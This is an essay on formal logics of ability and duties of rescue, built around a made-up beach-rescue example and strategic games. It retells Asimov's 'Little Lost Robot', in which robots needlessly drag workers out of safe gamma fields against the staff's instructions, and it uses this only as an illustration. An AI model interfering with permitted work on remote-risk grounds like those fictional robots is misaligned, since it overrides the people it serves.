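# Probabilistic Ability as a Condition on Duties to Prevent Harm

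## Why a duty to prevent harm needs a definition of ability

A duty to prevent harm is an obligation to keep a harm from happening when the agent would not be the one causing it. The familiar case is the duty of rescue, where a bystander might help someone already in danger. Such duties are usually subject to an ability condition: an agent has a duty to prevent a harm only if it is able to prevent it. Philosophers discuss this condition under the heading "ought implies can", while logicians and computer scientists have studied it through formal models of what an agent or group of agents can bring about.

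The ability condition is easy to apply when success is either certain or impossible. A parent standing beside a paddling pool can lift a child out of it, and a stranger in another country cannot. In most real rescues, though, the rescuer can only change the odds, often by an amount that depends on what other people do, and then it is unclear what "able to prevent" means. The agent's duties depend on whether it counts as able to prevent a drowning when it can cut the chance of one from 0.9 to 0.3, or when it can cut the chance to 0.05 but only if somebody else helps.

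### The inaction clause

Isaac Asimov's story *Runaround* (1942) contains a famous rule of this kind. The First Law, which is built into every robot's brain, forbids a robot to injure a human being or, "through inaction, allow a human being to come to harm". While the robot in the story circles a pool of selenium on Mercury, people on Earth are drowning and falling off ladders, and it does nothing to help them. If "allow" means only that the harm happened and the robot did not stop it, this robot is continuously breaking the First Law. So is every other robot, because a robot carrying out one rescue is not preventing the other harms that happen in the meantime.

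In ordinary English, one can allow only what one could have stopped, so a law against allowing harm already seems to include an ability condition. But anyone who wants a machine to follow that law still has to define when a machine could have stopped a harm.

In a later story, "Little Lost Robot", collected in *I, Robot* (1950), robots apply the condition themselves. The robot psychologist Susan Calvin has to find one robot with an altered First Law among sixty-three that look the same. She seats a man under a falling weight, which a force beam knocks aside at the last moment, and lays electric cables between him and the robots, who believe the cables are lethal. She expects the ordinary robots to run at the cables anyway, because the First Law outranks self-preservation, but none of them moves. One tells her afterwards that its own destruction would not have deterred it, but that "it was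 impossible to save the master". It says it would have died on the way, the weight would have fallen anyway, and someone else might later have come to harm because the robot was no longer there to help.

The cables were in fact harmless, because a relay would have cut the current at the first touch. The robots could have crossed them given the facts, but not given what they had reason to believe. So "able" has more than one reading even in a case without explicit probabilities.

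The robot's excuse relies on the general principle that an agent ought to do something only if it is able to do it. Writers usually trace this principle to Kant, but Gardner (2013), in *Reasons and Abilities*, points out that Kant argued in the other direction, from the fact that the moral law commands something to the conclusion that people are able to do it. Gardner also distinguishes several theses that share the same slogan. They concern duties, any reason for action at all, what the balance of reasons favours, and blame (though he does not regard the last as a proper version of the principle). The thesis about duties can hold without the thesis about reasons, since someone who cannot help people in need may have no duty to help them but still have a reason to. The ability condition is only the thesis about duties. Philosophers dispute even this thesis, but a duty to prevent harm with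 no such limit has the absurd result just described.

Gardner's second point, which matters more for what follows, is that every claim about ability is relative to a baseline, meaning a choice of which obstacles count and which to disregard. If we disregard none, then anything that kept an agent from acting, such as a bad mood, ignorance or bad luck, made the agent unable to act, and agents can do only what they in fact do. Gardner makes this argument about reasons, but it also applies to duties, because on this baseline nobody could ever fail in a duty. The obstacles that interest him are mostly in the agent's mind or body. When the result depends on luck and on other people, we must also decide which of those obstacles count. Suppose a robot can call a lifeguard to save a swimmer, but the lifeguard might stay in his chair, and the rescue has a one-in-twenty chance of failing. We must decide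 whether either of these possibilities makes the robot unable to save the swimmer.

### Agents, strategies and chance

The formal work uses the language of games. A game is any situation whose result depends on the choices of one or more agents. A state describes how things stand at a moment, for example that the swimmer is in trouble, the float is on its hook, and the lifeguard is in his chair. In each state, every agent has some available actions, and the agents' combined actions lead to the next state.

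A strategy is a plan that says what an agent does in each situation it may meet. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a robot that looks after a plant. The robot must decide in the morning and again in the afternoon whether to water the plant, and it may also rain. "Water" is an action, while "do nothing in the morning, then water in the afternoon if the morning was dry" is a strategy. The paper treats the environment as a second player with its own strategy, and the two strategies together determine everything that happens that day.

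A coalition is a set of agents who choose their strategies together, and it may have just one member. Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, define blame for coalitions: a coalition is to blame for an outcome if the outcome came about and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. Their example comes from a real shooting, in which a small child got hold of his grandfather's gun and killed his cousin. The grandfather has two actions, hiding the gun and leaving it exposed. Three courses of events are possible:

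- he hides the gun and the cousin lives;
- he exposes it and she lives;
- he exposes it and she dies.

If she dies, he is to blame even though he did nothing that forced her death, because hiding the gun would have ruled it out. Two axioms of the logic fit everyday judgement well enough. The empty coalition is never to blame for anything, and if a coalition is to blame for something, so is every larger coalition that contains it.

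Both papers define responsibility but not moral duty, and they disagree about when an agent could have prevented an outcome. Naumov and Tao require that the agent had a strategy that would have prevented it whatever everyone else did. De Giacomo and colleagues define a weaker notion, passive responsibility, for letting an outcome happen. It requires only that the agent had another strategy that would have avoided the outcome given the environment's actual strategy.

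Both definitions can be applied to a simplified beach, where all a robot can do is call the lifeguard. The swimmer certainly lives if the robot calls and the lifeguard responds, and certainly drowns otherwise. In this case, the lifeguard was ready to respond, but the robot stayed quiet. If one treats the lifeguard as the environment, the robot has passive responsibility for the drowning, because a call would have worked. On Naumov and Tao's definition, the robot by itself is not to blame, because the lifeguard might have ignored the call. Two careful definitions, applied to the same facts, therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the robot could have prevented the death.

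Neither definition involves probabilities. In the game with the gun, exposing the gun may or may not lead to a death, and the model does not represent the difference between a risk of one in ten and a risk of one in a million. A stochastic game can represent this difference because the agents' joint actions determine the probabilities of the possible next states rather than a single next state. This leaves two sources of uncertainty that are easy to confuse. The model assigns probabilities to chance events, such as whether a float thrown into the water lands within reach. It lists the other agents' options but assigns no probabilities to their choices unless someone adds a prediction of how those agents will behave.

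### The swimmer

The next example includes probabilities again. A robot on a beach sees a swimmer in trouble. The robot can wait, throw a float or call the lifeguard on duty, who may or may not act. The table uses made-up numbers to show the chance that the swimmer drowns for each combination of the robot's and lifeguard's choices.

| The robot | Lifeguard acts | Lifeguard does not act |
|---|---|---|
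| waits | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| throws a float | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| calls the lifeguard | 0.05 | 0.6 |

Waiting is the worst choice in both columns, but neither the float nor the call is better than the other in both. The float lowers the chance of drowning to 0.3 whether or not the lifeguard acts. The call is far better than the float if he acts. If he does not, the call still does some good, perhaps because another bather hears it, but the swimmer is twice as likely to drown as with the float.

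Because the scene lasts only one move, a strategy for the robot is either an action or a lottery over actions. For example, the robot could toss a fair coin to choose between the float and the call. The chance of drowning is then the average of the two rows, which is 0.175 if the lifeguard acts and 0.45 if he does not.

Ability also depends on which coalition is choosing. The robot and the lifeguard together can choose the combination of actions that leaves only a 0.05 chance of harm. The robot alone cannot, because it does not control what the lifeguard does. The table also does not include how likely the lifeguard is to act, or whether a call would make him more likely to. Those would be predictions about him, and two people could accept every number in the table and still disagree about them.

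Each entry is a chance of drowning, written p(a, b), where a is the robot's action and b is what the lifeguard does. For example, p(call, acts) = 0.05 and p(call, does not act) = 0.6.

### A schematic duty

The schema below is meant only to make definitions of ability easier to compare by putting them in a common form. Neither the schema nor its step from ability to duty comes from Naumov and Tao or from De Giacomo and colleagues.

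It needs two more terms. The threshold, written θ (theta), is the highest remaining probability of harm at which the harm still counts as prevented. The default course is what happens if the agent does not intervene, which on the beach means that the robot waits. An agent then has a duty to prevent a harm when both of these hold:

1. the agent has a strategy that keeps the chance of the harm at or below θ (the ability clause);
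2. the default course leaves the chance of the harm above θ (the default clause).

Let P(h | σ) be the probability of the harm h when the agent follows the strategy σ, let d be the strategy of not intervening, and let θ be a probability threshold. The agent has the duty when P(h | d) > θ and P(h | σ) ≤ θ for at least one σ it could follow.

This duty is crude because it leaves out what the agent would have to give up to carry out the rescue, who else the rescue might endanger, and what other duties the agent has at the time. "Ought implies can" supports the ability clause only as a necessary condition for a duty. Treating the two clauses together as sufficient is a simplification, and a full moral theory would add exceptions.

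A duty to prevent harm needs the default clause because the duty has to apply beforehand, when nobody yet knows whether the harm will happen. The clause therefore relies on the risk of harm on the default course, rather than on whether harm occurred. The clause would be redundant in a definition of blame, which can be limited to harms that happened. Naumov and Tao assign blame only for outcomes that came about, and De Giacomo and colleagues likewise start from a result that occurred.

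Suppose the ability clause alone were enough to create a duty. A man is wading in knee-deep water, and his chance of drowning is 0.001 if everyone leaves him alone. Let θ be 0.1. The robot can keep the chance at or below θ by standing still, so it would have a duty to prevent his drowning, and a similar duty for every other remote harm within its reach. These duties are formally harmless, because the robot meets them by standing still. But it is strange to have a duty to prevent a harm that was never likely, and an agent that takes "prevent" to mean "step in" will interfere with people needlessly.

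Asimov's robots did this. At the research base in "Little Lost Robot", men worked in gamma fields for periods too short for the radiation to hurt them. The nearest robot would rush in to drag the man out. In a very weak field it succeeded and the work stopped; in a slightly stronger one the radiation destroyed the robot before it reached him. When the staff explained that a man could safely stay for half an hour, the robots replied that he might forget and stay for an hour. The staff thought this a "wild off-chance". If θ is above zero and the chance of his forgetting and coming to harm is no greater than θ, the default clause is not satisfied and the robots had no duty to intervene. If θ is zero, any chance of harm satisfies the clause, and a robot would have had a duty to get the man out wherever it could be sure of doing so without his being harmed.

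The base's remedy was to order some robots built without the inaction clause, leaving only the ban on harming people. Calvin saw that such a robot could drop a heavy weight above a man, knowing it could catch the weight in time, and then decide not to. Once it let go, gravity would cause the harm and the robot would merely be failing to act. Her example is a good reason to keep a duty to prevent harm and look for the right limits to it.

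In the schema those limits depend on the ability clause, and the ability clause has a gap. P(h | σ) has no definite value until one says how the lifeguard comes into it. For the float it is 0.3 either way, so with θ at 0.4 the robot has a duty on any reading that asks only for a chance of harm no greater than θ. (Waiting leaves at least 0.5, which is above that threshold whatever the lifeguard does.) With θ at 0.1 the float is not good enough, and calling is good enough if the lifeguard acts and nowhere near if he does not. There are four main views of what ability requires in such a case:

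- On the view that ability means a guarantee in every case, an agent can prevent a harm only if it has a strategy under which the harm occurs in no possible course of events.
- On the view that ability means a guaranteed probability, it must have a strategy that keeps the chance of the harm at or below θ whatever the other agents do.
- On the view that ability means success against expected behaviour, it must have a strategy that keeps the chance at or below θ if the others behave as a stated prediction says they will.
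- On the view that preventability comes in degrees, a harm is more or less preventable according to how far the agent can lower its chance, and no cut-off divides the agents who can prevent it from those who cannot.

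## The view that ability means a guarantee in every case

The most demanding of the four views, on which only a guarantee counts as ability, has its standard formal version in alternating-time temporal logic (ATL), a language that computer scientists use to check what the parts of a system can make happen over time. Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman (2002), in *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic*, write ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ for "the coalition A can force γ", where γ is a condition on a whole course of events, such as "the train never enters the gate". They explain the formula as a game. A protagonist chooses moves for the members of A, an antagonist then chooses moves for everyone else, and the combined moves determine the next state. The game continues forever and produces a path, which is an infinite sequence of states. The protagonist wins if the path satisfies γ, and the formula is true if the protagonist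 has a way of playing that always wins. Written out:

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩γ is true in a state q when there is a strategy for A such that γ holds on every path that starts in q and is consistent with that strategy.

A path is consistent with a strategy if the coalition's moves along the path are the ones the strategy prescribes, whatever everyone else does. For a duty to prevent harm, γ is "the harm never occurs".

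One of their examples is a railway crossing with two agents, a train and a gate controller. The train can stay outside the gate or request entry. The controller can then grant the request, refuse it or postpone the decision, and a train that has permission can enter or give the permission up. While the train has no permission, the controller alone can keep it out, because refusing every request keeps the train out on every path. The controller loses this ability once it grants permission, because the train moves next. The controller also can't make the train enter, because the train might never request entry. Together, the train and the controller can bring about either result.

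In ATL the players' combined moves determine the next state exactly, so there are no chance events. To apply the clause to the beach, we have to add chance as an extra player, outside every coalition, whose moves determine, for example, whether the float lands within reach. A strategy then has to succeed whatever happens by chance and whatever the other players outside the coalition do.

### Some choice, every outcome

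The pattern in this clause (some choice such that every outcome is a success) is older than ATL, and philosophers arrived at it by thinking about luck. In the 1970s, Anthony Kenny argued that being able to do something must require more than a possible course of events in which one does it. Otherwise, a hopeless darts player would be able to hit the bull's-eye, because her next throw might hit it by luck. Kenny used cases like this to make his argument.

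He also described a player who is able to hit the board reliably but can't aim more precisely than that. She is not able to hit the upper half or the lower half, even though any dart that hits the board lands in one of them. If ability required only one possible course of events in which she succeeds, she would be able to hit at least one of the halves, because any course in which she hits the board is also one in which she hits a half.

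Kenny concluded that no analysis in terms of possible courses of events could capture ability. Brown's 1988 logic of ability kept the possible courses but added a second quantifier. Boylan (2019), in *Abilities and success*, summarises Brown's view together with two later ones that he treats as equivalent. On these views, an agent can do something if at least one set of possible worlds open to it contains only worlds in which it does that thing. Each set can be read as the ways things might go if the agent makes a particular choice. When Kenny's second player throws, the dart lands on the board in every world in the set, but in the upper half in only some of them. On this analysis, she can hit the board but cannot hit either half. The hopeless player cannot hit the bull's-eye, because no choice open to that player leads to a bull's-eye in every world.

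Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", has the same pattern. Time branches, and a history is one complete course of events. In Horty and Belnap's *The deliberative stit* (1995), an agent sees to it that A if A holds in every history compatible with the agent's present choice and fails in some other history that passes through the same moment. The second condition means that no one can see to it that the sun rises. ATL lacks this condition, so every coalition can "force" whatever was going to happen anyway. In the schematic duty, the default clause excludes such cases, because a harm that could not have happened has no chance of happening on the default course.

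Kenny's players show that a lucky hit is not enough for ability, but they don't show that ability requires a guarantee. A professional who hits the bull's-eye nine times out of ten is able to hit it by any ordinary standard, even though none of her throws is guaranteed to hit. *Ability and Possibility*, a paper on what ability statements mean, supports only the weaker conclusion. It distinguishes a sense of ability in which accidental success is enough from a stronger sense in which it isn't, and it gives the stronger sense a central role in normative contexts.

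Boylan objects instead that "she did it, so she was able to" and "she does it, so she can" are not equivalent inferences, whereas the pattern implies that either both are valid or neither is. This may well be a problem for the pattern as an account of the word "can", but it matters less for duties, which have to apply before anyone knows where the dart will land.

### From ability to blame

Naumov and Tao's definition of blame follows the same pattern. A coalition is to blame for a harm if the harm occurred and the coalition had a strategy to prevent it. They call a combination of everyone's actions with a resulting outcome a "play". The strategy must be a combination of actions for the coalition's members such that the harm does not occur in any play where they take those actions. The definition ignores how much the coalition would have had to sacrifice to guarantee this, which other work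 on degrees of blame takes into account.

Two of their axioms depend on the guarantee. Under one, a coalition that is to blame for an outcome on one play is to blame for it on every play where the outcome occurs. This is because whether the coalition has a sure way to prevent the outcome depends on the game, not on what people did in a particular play.

The other axiom lets blame combine across separate coalitions. Say a father can guarantee that his son doesn't drown, and a neighbour can guarantee that her daughter doesn't. If either child drowns, the two adults are jointly to blame for the fact that a child drowned, because they could have used both methods at once. Methods that only usually work can be less reliable in combination. If each rescue fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one child drowns is 0.19.

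### Knowing which action would have worked

An agent can have an action that is sure to prevent a harm without knowing which action it is. *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (Naumov and Tao, 2018) describes a self-driving truck whose brakes fail as it and a car approach the same intersection. If the truck is going slowly, the car's driver avoids it by speeding up and hits it by slowing down. If the truck is going fast, the reverse is true. She can't tell whether it is going slowly or fast. She slows down, but the truck is going slowly, and they collide.

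On the original definition she is to blame, because speeding up would certainly have avoided the collision. Naumov and Tao think a court would be unlikely to agree, so they also require the same action to work in every initial state that the agent cannot tell apart from the actual one. Neither of the driver's actions works at both speeds, so she is not to blame under the revised definition. A self-driving car in her place would be to blame if it had received the truck's exact speed by radio.

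The robots behind the electric cables in "Little Lost Robot" are in the same position as the driver, because the cables were harmless but the robots could not tell them from lethal ones.

This definition treats knowledge, like ability, as all-or-nothing. The model includes which speeds the driver can't rule out, but not how likely she thinks each one is. If she had been 99 per cent sure that the truck was slow and had braked anyway, she would still not be to blame under this definition.

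### The duty to warn

Sometimes one agent knows how to prevent a harm and a different agent can do it. *Duty to Warn in Strategic Games* (Naumov and Tao, 2019) introduces an operator for this situation, read as "C knew how D could have prevented φ", where C and D are coalitions and φ is an outcome. The formula is true when φ happened and D had an action that would have prevented φ in every initial state that C could not tell apart from the actual one.

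Their example is Prosenjit Poddar's killing of Tatiana Tarasoff in California in October 1969. Poddar, a graduate student at Berkeley, had told Lawrence Moore, a psychiatrist at the university's clinic, that he intended to buy a gun and murder her. Moore reported this to the campus police. Tarasoff's parents later sued the university, and in 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist whose patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone must use reasonable care to protect that person, which may include warning them.

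The model has two possible initial states, October and November, named for the month when Poddar's depression is at its worst. Poddar can attack or not attack. The parents, treated as a single agent, can take Tatiana on holiday in October or in November. She dies if he attacks in the month of his crisis while she is at home, and otherwise she lives. The actual state is October. Unlike the parents, the university can tell the two states apart.

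Poddar is to blame on his own account, because he knew that not attacking Tatiana would keep her alive in either month. Her parents are not to blame, because each holiday would have saved her in one month but not the other, and they didn't know which month it was. The university did know, and an October holiday would have saved her whatever Poddar did. The university therefore knew how the parents could have prevented her death, so the duty-to-warn formula is true of it.

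Much of this result comes from simplifications in the model. Naumov and Tao describe a long holiday as likely to prevent the death, but in their game the right holiday always prevents it. The university has no actions in the game, so nobody in the model can give a warning. The formula depends only on what the university knew and what the parents could have done, so it would still be true if the university had telephoned the parents and they had gone away in November anyway.

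So the operator picks out agents who had information that someone else could have used, whether or not they passed it on. The step from having that information to having a duty comes from the court's ruling. The court did not require a guarantee. Its standard of "reasonable care" in the face of "serious danger" suits a case where both the threat and the remedy are uncertain.

### Why one might insist on a guarantee

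This view's main advantage is that it needs no probabilities. We can decide whether the grandfather could have prevented the shooting without estimating how likely a four-year-old is to find a gun and fire it, and we can apply the duty-to-warn formula without estimating how likely Poddar was to attack. Such probabilities are hard to establish and open to dispute, especially when they concern what a particular person will freely choose to do.

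The proofs are also clean. Naumov and Tao show that their axioms are sound and complete, which means that one can derive from them exactly the formulas that hold in every game. Alur and colleagues show that a computer can check an ATL formula in time that grows only linearly with the size of the game and the length of the formula. (The game itself can be very large, because the number of states usually grows exponentially with the description of the system.)

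The view also seems right for settings where failure is intolerable. In *What Agents Can Probably Enforce*, Bulling and Jamroga propose a probabilistic alternative to the "all-or-nothing" standard of ATL, but they concede that in life-critical systems, security protocols and space missions it is essential that nothing can go wrong. A duty of rescue is as life-critical as any duty, so a guarantee seems to be the right standard there too.

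I think this concession is weaker support than it looks, because it is about what designers should demand of a system. An engineer who has to guarantee that no train enters a closed crossing must keep working until she can, so a stricter standard gives her more to do. In the ability clause, a stricter standard reduces the number of rescues anyone has a duty to attempt, because an agent that can't guarantee the result counts as unable to prevent the harm and so has no duty to prevent it.

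Bulling and Jamroga also attach the proviso that the model's assumptions must be correct. The gate controller can keep the train out only because the model contains no trains with failed brakes. Hiding the gun saves the cousin only because the model contains no play in which the child finds it anyway. Whoever built these models presumably left such possibilities out because they were remote, which is already a rough judgement of probability. So the view doesn't entirely avoid disputes about probability, since people can still disagree about whether a possibility is likely enough to include in the model.

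### The swimmer nobody can save

The view gives a bad result in the beach example, where the model includes small chances. The swimmer might drown if the robot throws the float, and he might drown even if the robot calls and the lifeguard acts, since the lowest chance of drowning in the table is 0.05. Tossing a coin to choose between the float and the call doesn't help, because an average of positive chances is still positive. The robot has no strategy that rules out the drowning, so on this view it fails the ability clause and has no duty to prevent the death.

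The lifeguard has no such strategy either, nor do the two of them together. Suppose they both stand and watch while the swimmer drowns. Under Naumov and Tao's definition, the coalition of everyone on the beach is not to blame for his death. No smaller coalition is to blame either, because any coalition that contains a blameworthy one is itself to blame.

Even if calling a willing lifeguard left only a one-in-a-million chance of drowning, the drowning would not count as preventable on this view. In the schema, the view amounts to setting θ at zero, at least in a scene as short as this one (over endless runs, an outcome can have probability one without being certain). The robot would then have a duty to get the man out of knee-deep water, if it could be certain of doing so safely, but no duty towards the swimmer, who is far more likely to drown.

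### Best effort

Defenders of worst-case reasoning can reply, without using probabilities, that one strategy may be better than another even when no strategy guarantees success. De Giacomo and colleagues make this precise in LTLf, a temporal logic for finite runs. One strategy dominates another if it achieves the goal against every environment strategy that the other succeeds against. The dominance is strict if the first strategy also succeeds against some environment strategy that defeats the second. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates. A best-effort strategy always exists, and if some strategy guarantees the goal, then every best-effort strategy does too.

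Parker, Grandi and Lorini (2024), in *Responsibility in a Multi-Value Strategic Setting*, use dominance to strengthen the notion of passive responsibility. An agent has *inexcusable* passive responsibility for an outcome if it had another strategy that would have avoided the outcome in the actual circumstances and that also dominates the strategy it used. In their courtroom illustration, an accuser points to an available alternative that would have prevented the outcome. The agent can answer that the alternative might have turned out worse, but this excuse fails if the alternative dominates what the agent did. An agent that follows a best-effort strategy for avoiding a harm never incurs inexcusable responsibility for it. Parker and colleagues consider this sort of reasoning particularly useful when an agent can't always guarantee a crucial value, which is the robot's problem.

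Both papers are about responsibility, so applying their ideas to duty is an extension. The natural rule is that an agent must not follow a strategy if another strictly dominates it for avoiding the harm. Horty (1996) set a precedent in stit logic with *Agency and obligation*, which bases an account of what an agent ought to do on a dominance ordering adapted from decision theory.

Whether this rule gives the robot a duty to help depends on how we model the swimmer's luck. LTLf has no probabilities, so luck has to be part of the environment's strategy, which determines whether the swimmer lives for each thing the robot might do. Suppose every pattern of results is possible. In one pattern, the swimmer lives if the robot waits and drowns otherwise, perhaps because the float hits him on the head and the shouting makes him panic. Only waiting works against this pattern, so no other strategy dominates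 waiting. Waiting then counts as a best-effort strategy, and the robot has an excuse for standing by.

The plant example from De Giacomo and colleagues contains a harmless version of the same problem. If the goal is for the plant to get water exactly once, then never watering it is a best-effort strategy, because it might rain once.

We get a better answer from a different model, which leaves out the call and assumes that the swimmer is already in one of three conditions before the robot acts: he will survive without help, he will survive only with a float, or he will drown regardless. If the robot throws the float, he survives in every condition where he would survive if it waited, and also in the second condition. Throwing the float therefore strictly dominates waiting, so the robot has a duty not to wait.

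The robot can't escape responsibility afterwards by saying that the swimmer may have been beyond help. When only the actual course of events is known, De Giacomo and colleagues hold an agent responsible if it would be responsible under at least one environment strategy consistent with what happened. Here the reply does restore a duty of rescue, without requiring a guarantee of success or any probabilities.

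But the duty disappears again if we add a fourth condition, in which the swimmer would survive if left alone but gets tangled in the float's rope and drowns. Waiting is then a best-effort strategy, even if the fourth condition has only a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. Many real rescues carry some risk like this. Pulling a driver out of a burning car can injure his spine, and an emergency operation can kill a patient who would have recovered without it.

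Even where the duty still applies, it gives the robot no basis for choosing between the float and the call. Each works in some cases where the other fails, so neither dominates and both are best-effort strategies. The robot may choose either one, even if it is practically certain that the lifeguard will act. Throwing the float would count as the robot's best effort even if it saved only one swimmer in a million, provided the call would not have saved that swimmer.

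The reply also no longer uses the definition of ability that it was meant to defend. Any duty the robot has to throw the float now rests on throwing being better than waiting, even though the robot still can't guarantee that the swimmer will live. That seems a sensible basis for a duty of rescue, but it doesn't require a guarantee. The reply keeps only the original view's assumption that the likelihood of each case doesn't matter, which is why the robot may throw the nearly useless float when it could have called the lifeguard.

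## The view that ability means a guaranteed probability whatever others do

The obvious way to repair the swimmer's case is to put the probability of each chance event back into the model. Ability then requires a high enough probability of success instead of certainty, but the agent still can't count on how other people will behave. On this view, the robot can prevent the drowning if it has a strategy that keeps the chance of drowning at or below θ, whatever everyone else on the beach does.

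### The game and the formula

The model is a concurrent stochastic game. Zhang and Pang (2010), in *On Probabilistic Alternating Simulations*, build one from five parts:

- a finite set of players;
- a finite set of states, one of which is the starting state;
- a set of actions for each player;
- labels that list the basic facts true in each state;
- a transition function, which takes a state and one action from each player and returns a probability for every possible next state.

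"Concurrent" means that the players choose simultaneously, without seeing one another's current choices. The transition function now represents chance directly, so we no longer have to model it as a player that might choose the worst outcome.

A player's strategy assigns probabilities to their actions, given the states visited so far. This assumes that players see every state and remember all the earlier ones, though a rescuer in fog may not see every state. Once every player has a strategy, only chance is left to determine what happens, so any condition on the course of events has a definite probability.

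Chen and Lu introduced probabilistic ATL, or PATL, in 2007. It adds a bound to ATL's formula for "can force":

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩≥α ψ is true in a state s when there are strategies for the members of A such that, for all strategies of the players outside A, the courses of events that start in s and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least α.

The coalition's strategy comes first in this clause, so it has to succeed against the worst reply the other players could make. They may know that the robot will toss a coin to choose between the float and the call, but they don't know how the coin will land, because everyone moves at once.

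A PATL formula can set a minimum probability for a good result or a maximum for a bad one. Zhang and Pang prove that the two are interchangeable. Once every player has chosen a strategy, the probability that the swimmer survives and the probability that he drowns add up to one. If a strategy gives him at least probability α of surviving against every reply, it also gives him at most probability 1 − α of drowning. So a robot that can keep him alive with probability at least 0.7 can use the same strategy to keep his chance of drowning to at most 0.3.

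PATL describes ability but has no operator for duty. The schema links ability to duty. Its ability clause lacks a definition, which the PATL clause supplies, with θ set to 1 − α.

### The guaranteed harm level

Instead of fixing a threshold and asking whether the agent can meet it, we can ask for the lowest threshold it could meet. This number is the agent's guaranteed harm level, G. To find it, take each of the agent's strategies in turn and work out the highest chance of harm that the others could produce in reply. Then pick the strategy for which that figure is lowest:

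G = min over σ of max over τ of P(h | σ, τ)

Here σ ranges over the agent's strategies and τ over the combined strategies of everyone else. The agent is able to prevent the harm when G ≤ θ. Chen, Forejt and colleagues, in *Automatic Verification of Competitive Stochastic Systems*, define the same quantity for any coalition and any condition on the course of events. They use "infimum" and "supremum" instead of "min" and "max" because an endless game may have no best strategy or worst reply.

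On the beach, the worst-case chance of drowning is 0.9 if the robot waits, 0.6 if it makes the call, and 0.3 if it throws the float. The robot's guaranteed harm level is therefore 0.3, which it reaches by throwing the float.

A lottery over the three actions can't do better, because if the lifeguard stays in his chair, the chance of drowning is a weighted average of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which can't be below 0.3.

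This argument also shows that the lifeguard can keep the chance of drowning at 0.3 or above by doing nothing, while the robot can keep it at 0.3 or below. Zhang and Pang cite a general theorem, determinacy, by which the two limits are always equal in games like these. If an agent can't guarantee that harm stays below some figure, that is because the other players could together keep it at that figure or as close to it as they like.

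Randomising does help in other games. *Concurrent Reachability Games* (de Alfaro, Henzinger and Kupferman 2007) describes a game called left-or-right, in which one player throws a snowball at one of two windows while the other chooses a window to stand behind. If the thrower follows any fixed plan, the other player has a plan that makes him miss every time. If he tosses a coin, he hits her half the time whatever she does. A firefighter is in the same position if he has time to search only one of two rooms for a frightened child who is hiding from him. His guaranteed chance of finding the child is zero if he follows a fixed rule and one half if he tosses a coin.

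### Rescues that take several moves

Most rescues last longer than one move, and then the harm level of a state depends on the harm levels of the states that can follow it. Suppose that the swimmer starts near the shore and may drift out. In each round, the robot and the lifeguard choose at the same time. These numbers are again made up:

| Swimmer's position | The robot | Lifeguard acts | Lifeguard does not act |
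|---|---|---|---|
| near | throws the float | saved 0.5, still near 0.3, drifts out 0.2 | the same |
| near | calls | saved 0.95, drowns 0.05 | drifts out |
| far out | paddles out on a board | saved 0.8, drowns 0.2 | saved 0.5, drowns 0.5 |
| far out | calls | saved 0.9, drowns 0.1 | saved 0.1, drowns 0.9 |

The standard method for computing the harm levels is value iteration. It assigns level 0 to "saved" and level 1 to "drowned", and starts the two undecided positions at 0. To update an undecided position, it averages the current levels of the next states for each pair of choices, weighted by their probabilities. For each of the robot's actions, it takes the higher of the averages for the lifeguard's two choices, and the lowest of these becomes the position's new level. After k updates, each level is the lowest chance of drowning within k rounds that the robot can guarantee.

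1. The first update gives "far out" a level of 0.5, because the board's worst case is 0.5 and the call's is 0.9. "Near" stays at 0, since the float can't lead to a drowning within one round.
2. In the second update, the float gives "near" a level of 0.3 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. The call could leave the swimmer far out, where the level is 0.5, so the robot prefers the float.
3. The third update gives "near" a level of 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.13.
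4. The next two give 0.139 and about 0.142.

The numbers approach 1/7, or about 0.143, which is the solution of x = 0.3x + 0.1. Lotteries make no difference here, because if the lifeguard never acts, the robot's best action is the float near the shore and the board further out. In general, each update involves solving a small game at every state, and the solution may be a lottery. The update is simpler in turn-based games, where only one player chooses at a time and Chen and colleagues need only the highest or lowest average at each state.

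With θ at 0.15, the robot can prevent the drowning while the swimmer is near the shore, but not once he has drifted out. A robot that hesitates too long may therefore lose its ability, and with it the duty under the schema. So it matters that the duty already applied in the earlier state, when the robot could still have met it.

The bound in PATL applies to the whole course of events. A rule could instead bound the risk at each step, and Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning about Strategic Abilities in Stochastic Multi-agent Systems*, define a related logic that can express such rules. One of their formulas requires a coalition to be able, at every step, to stay within a safe region with probability at least 0.9. They show that PATL can't express this condition. The protection is also much weaker than it may sound, because ten steps at 0.9 each leave only about a 0.35 chance of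 staying safe throughout. A machine that met such a threshold every minute could still let most of the people in its care come to harm over an hour.

### Certain, with probability one, and arbitrarily close to one

A guarantee of success can have three different strengths even at the top of the scale. De Alfaro and colleagues define them for reachability, which means getting to a target state at some point:

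- *sure*: the player has a strategy that reaches the target in every possible course of events;
- *almost sure*: the player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability one, whatever the opponent does;
- *limit sure*: for every ε above zero, however small, the player has a strategy that reaches the target with probability greater than 1 − ε, whatever the opponent does.

Left-or-right separates the first two because the thrower's success is almost sure but not sure. If he tosses a coin in every round, the chance that he has missed every time halves with each throw, so an endless series of misses has probability zero. Such a series is still possible, however, so ATL's requirement of a guarantee in every case is not met.

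They separate the last two with a game called hide-or-run, which goes back to Kumar and Shiau (1981). A player hides behind a small hill and wants to get home, while his opponent has a single snowball. In each round he hides or runs, and she waits or throws. If he runs while she waits, he gets home. If he runs as she throws, he gets wet. If he hides as she throws, she has no snowball left and he can go home. If he hides and she waits, they play another round.

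Suppose he runs with probability p in every round. If she never throws, he will eventually run and get home. If she does throw, he runs in that round with probability at most p, so he gets home with probability at least 1 − p. He can bring this as close to one as he likes by making p smaller, but he can't set p to zero, because then he never runs and she can wait forever. He therefore has no best strategy, and his success is limit sure but not almost sure.

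It may also be slow. If p is 0.001 and his opponent never throws, he waits a thousand rounds on average. De Alfaro and colleagues show that when success is only limit sure, even the expected time to reach the target has no upper bound.

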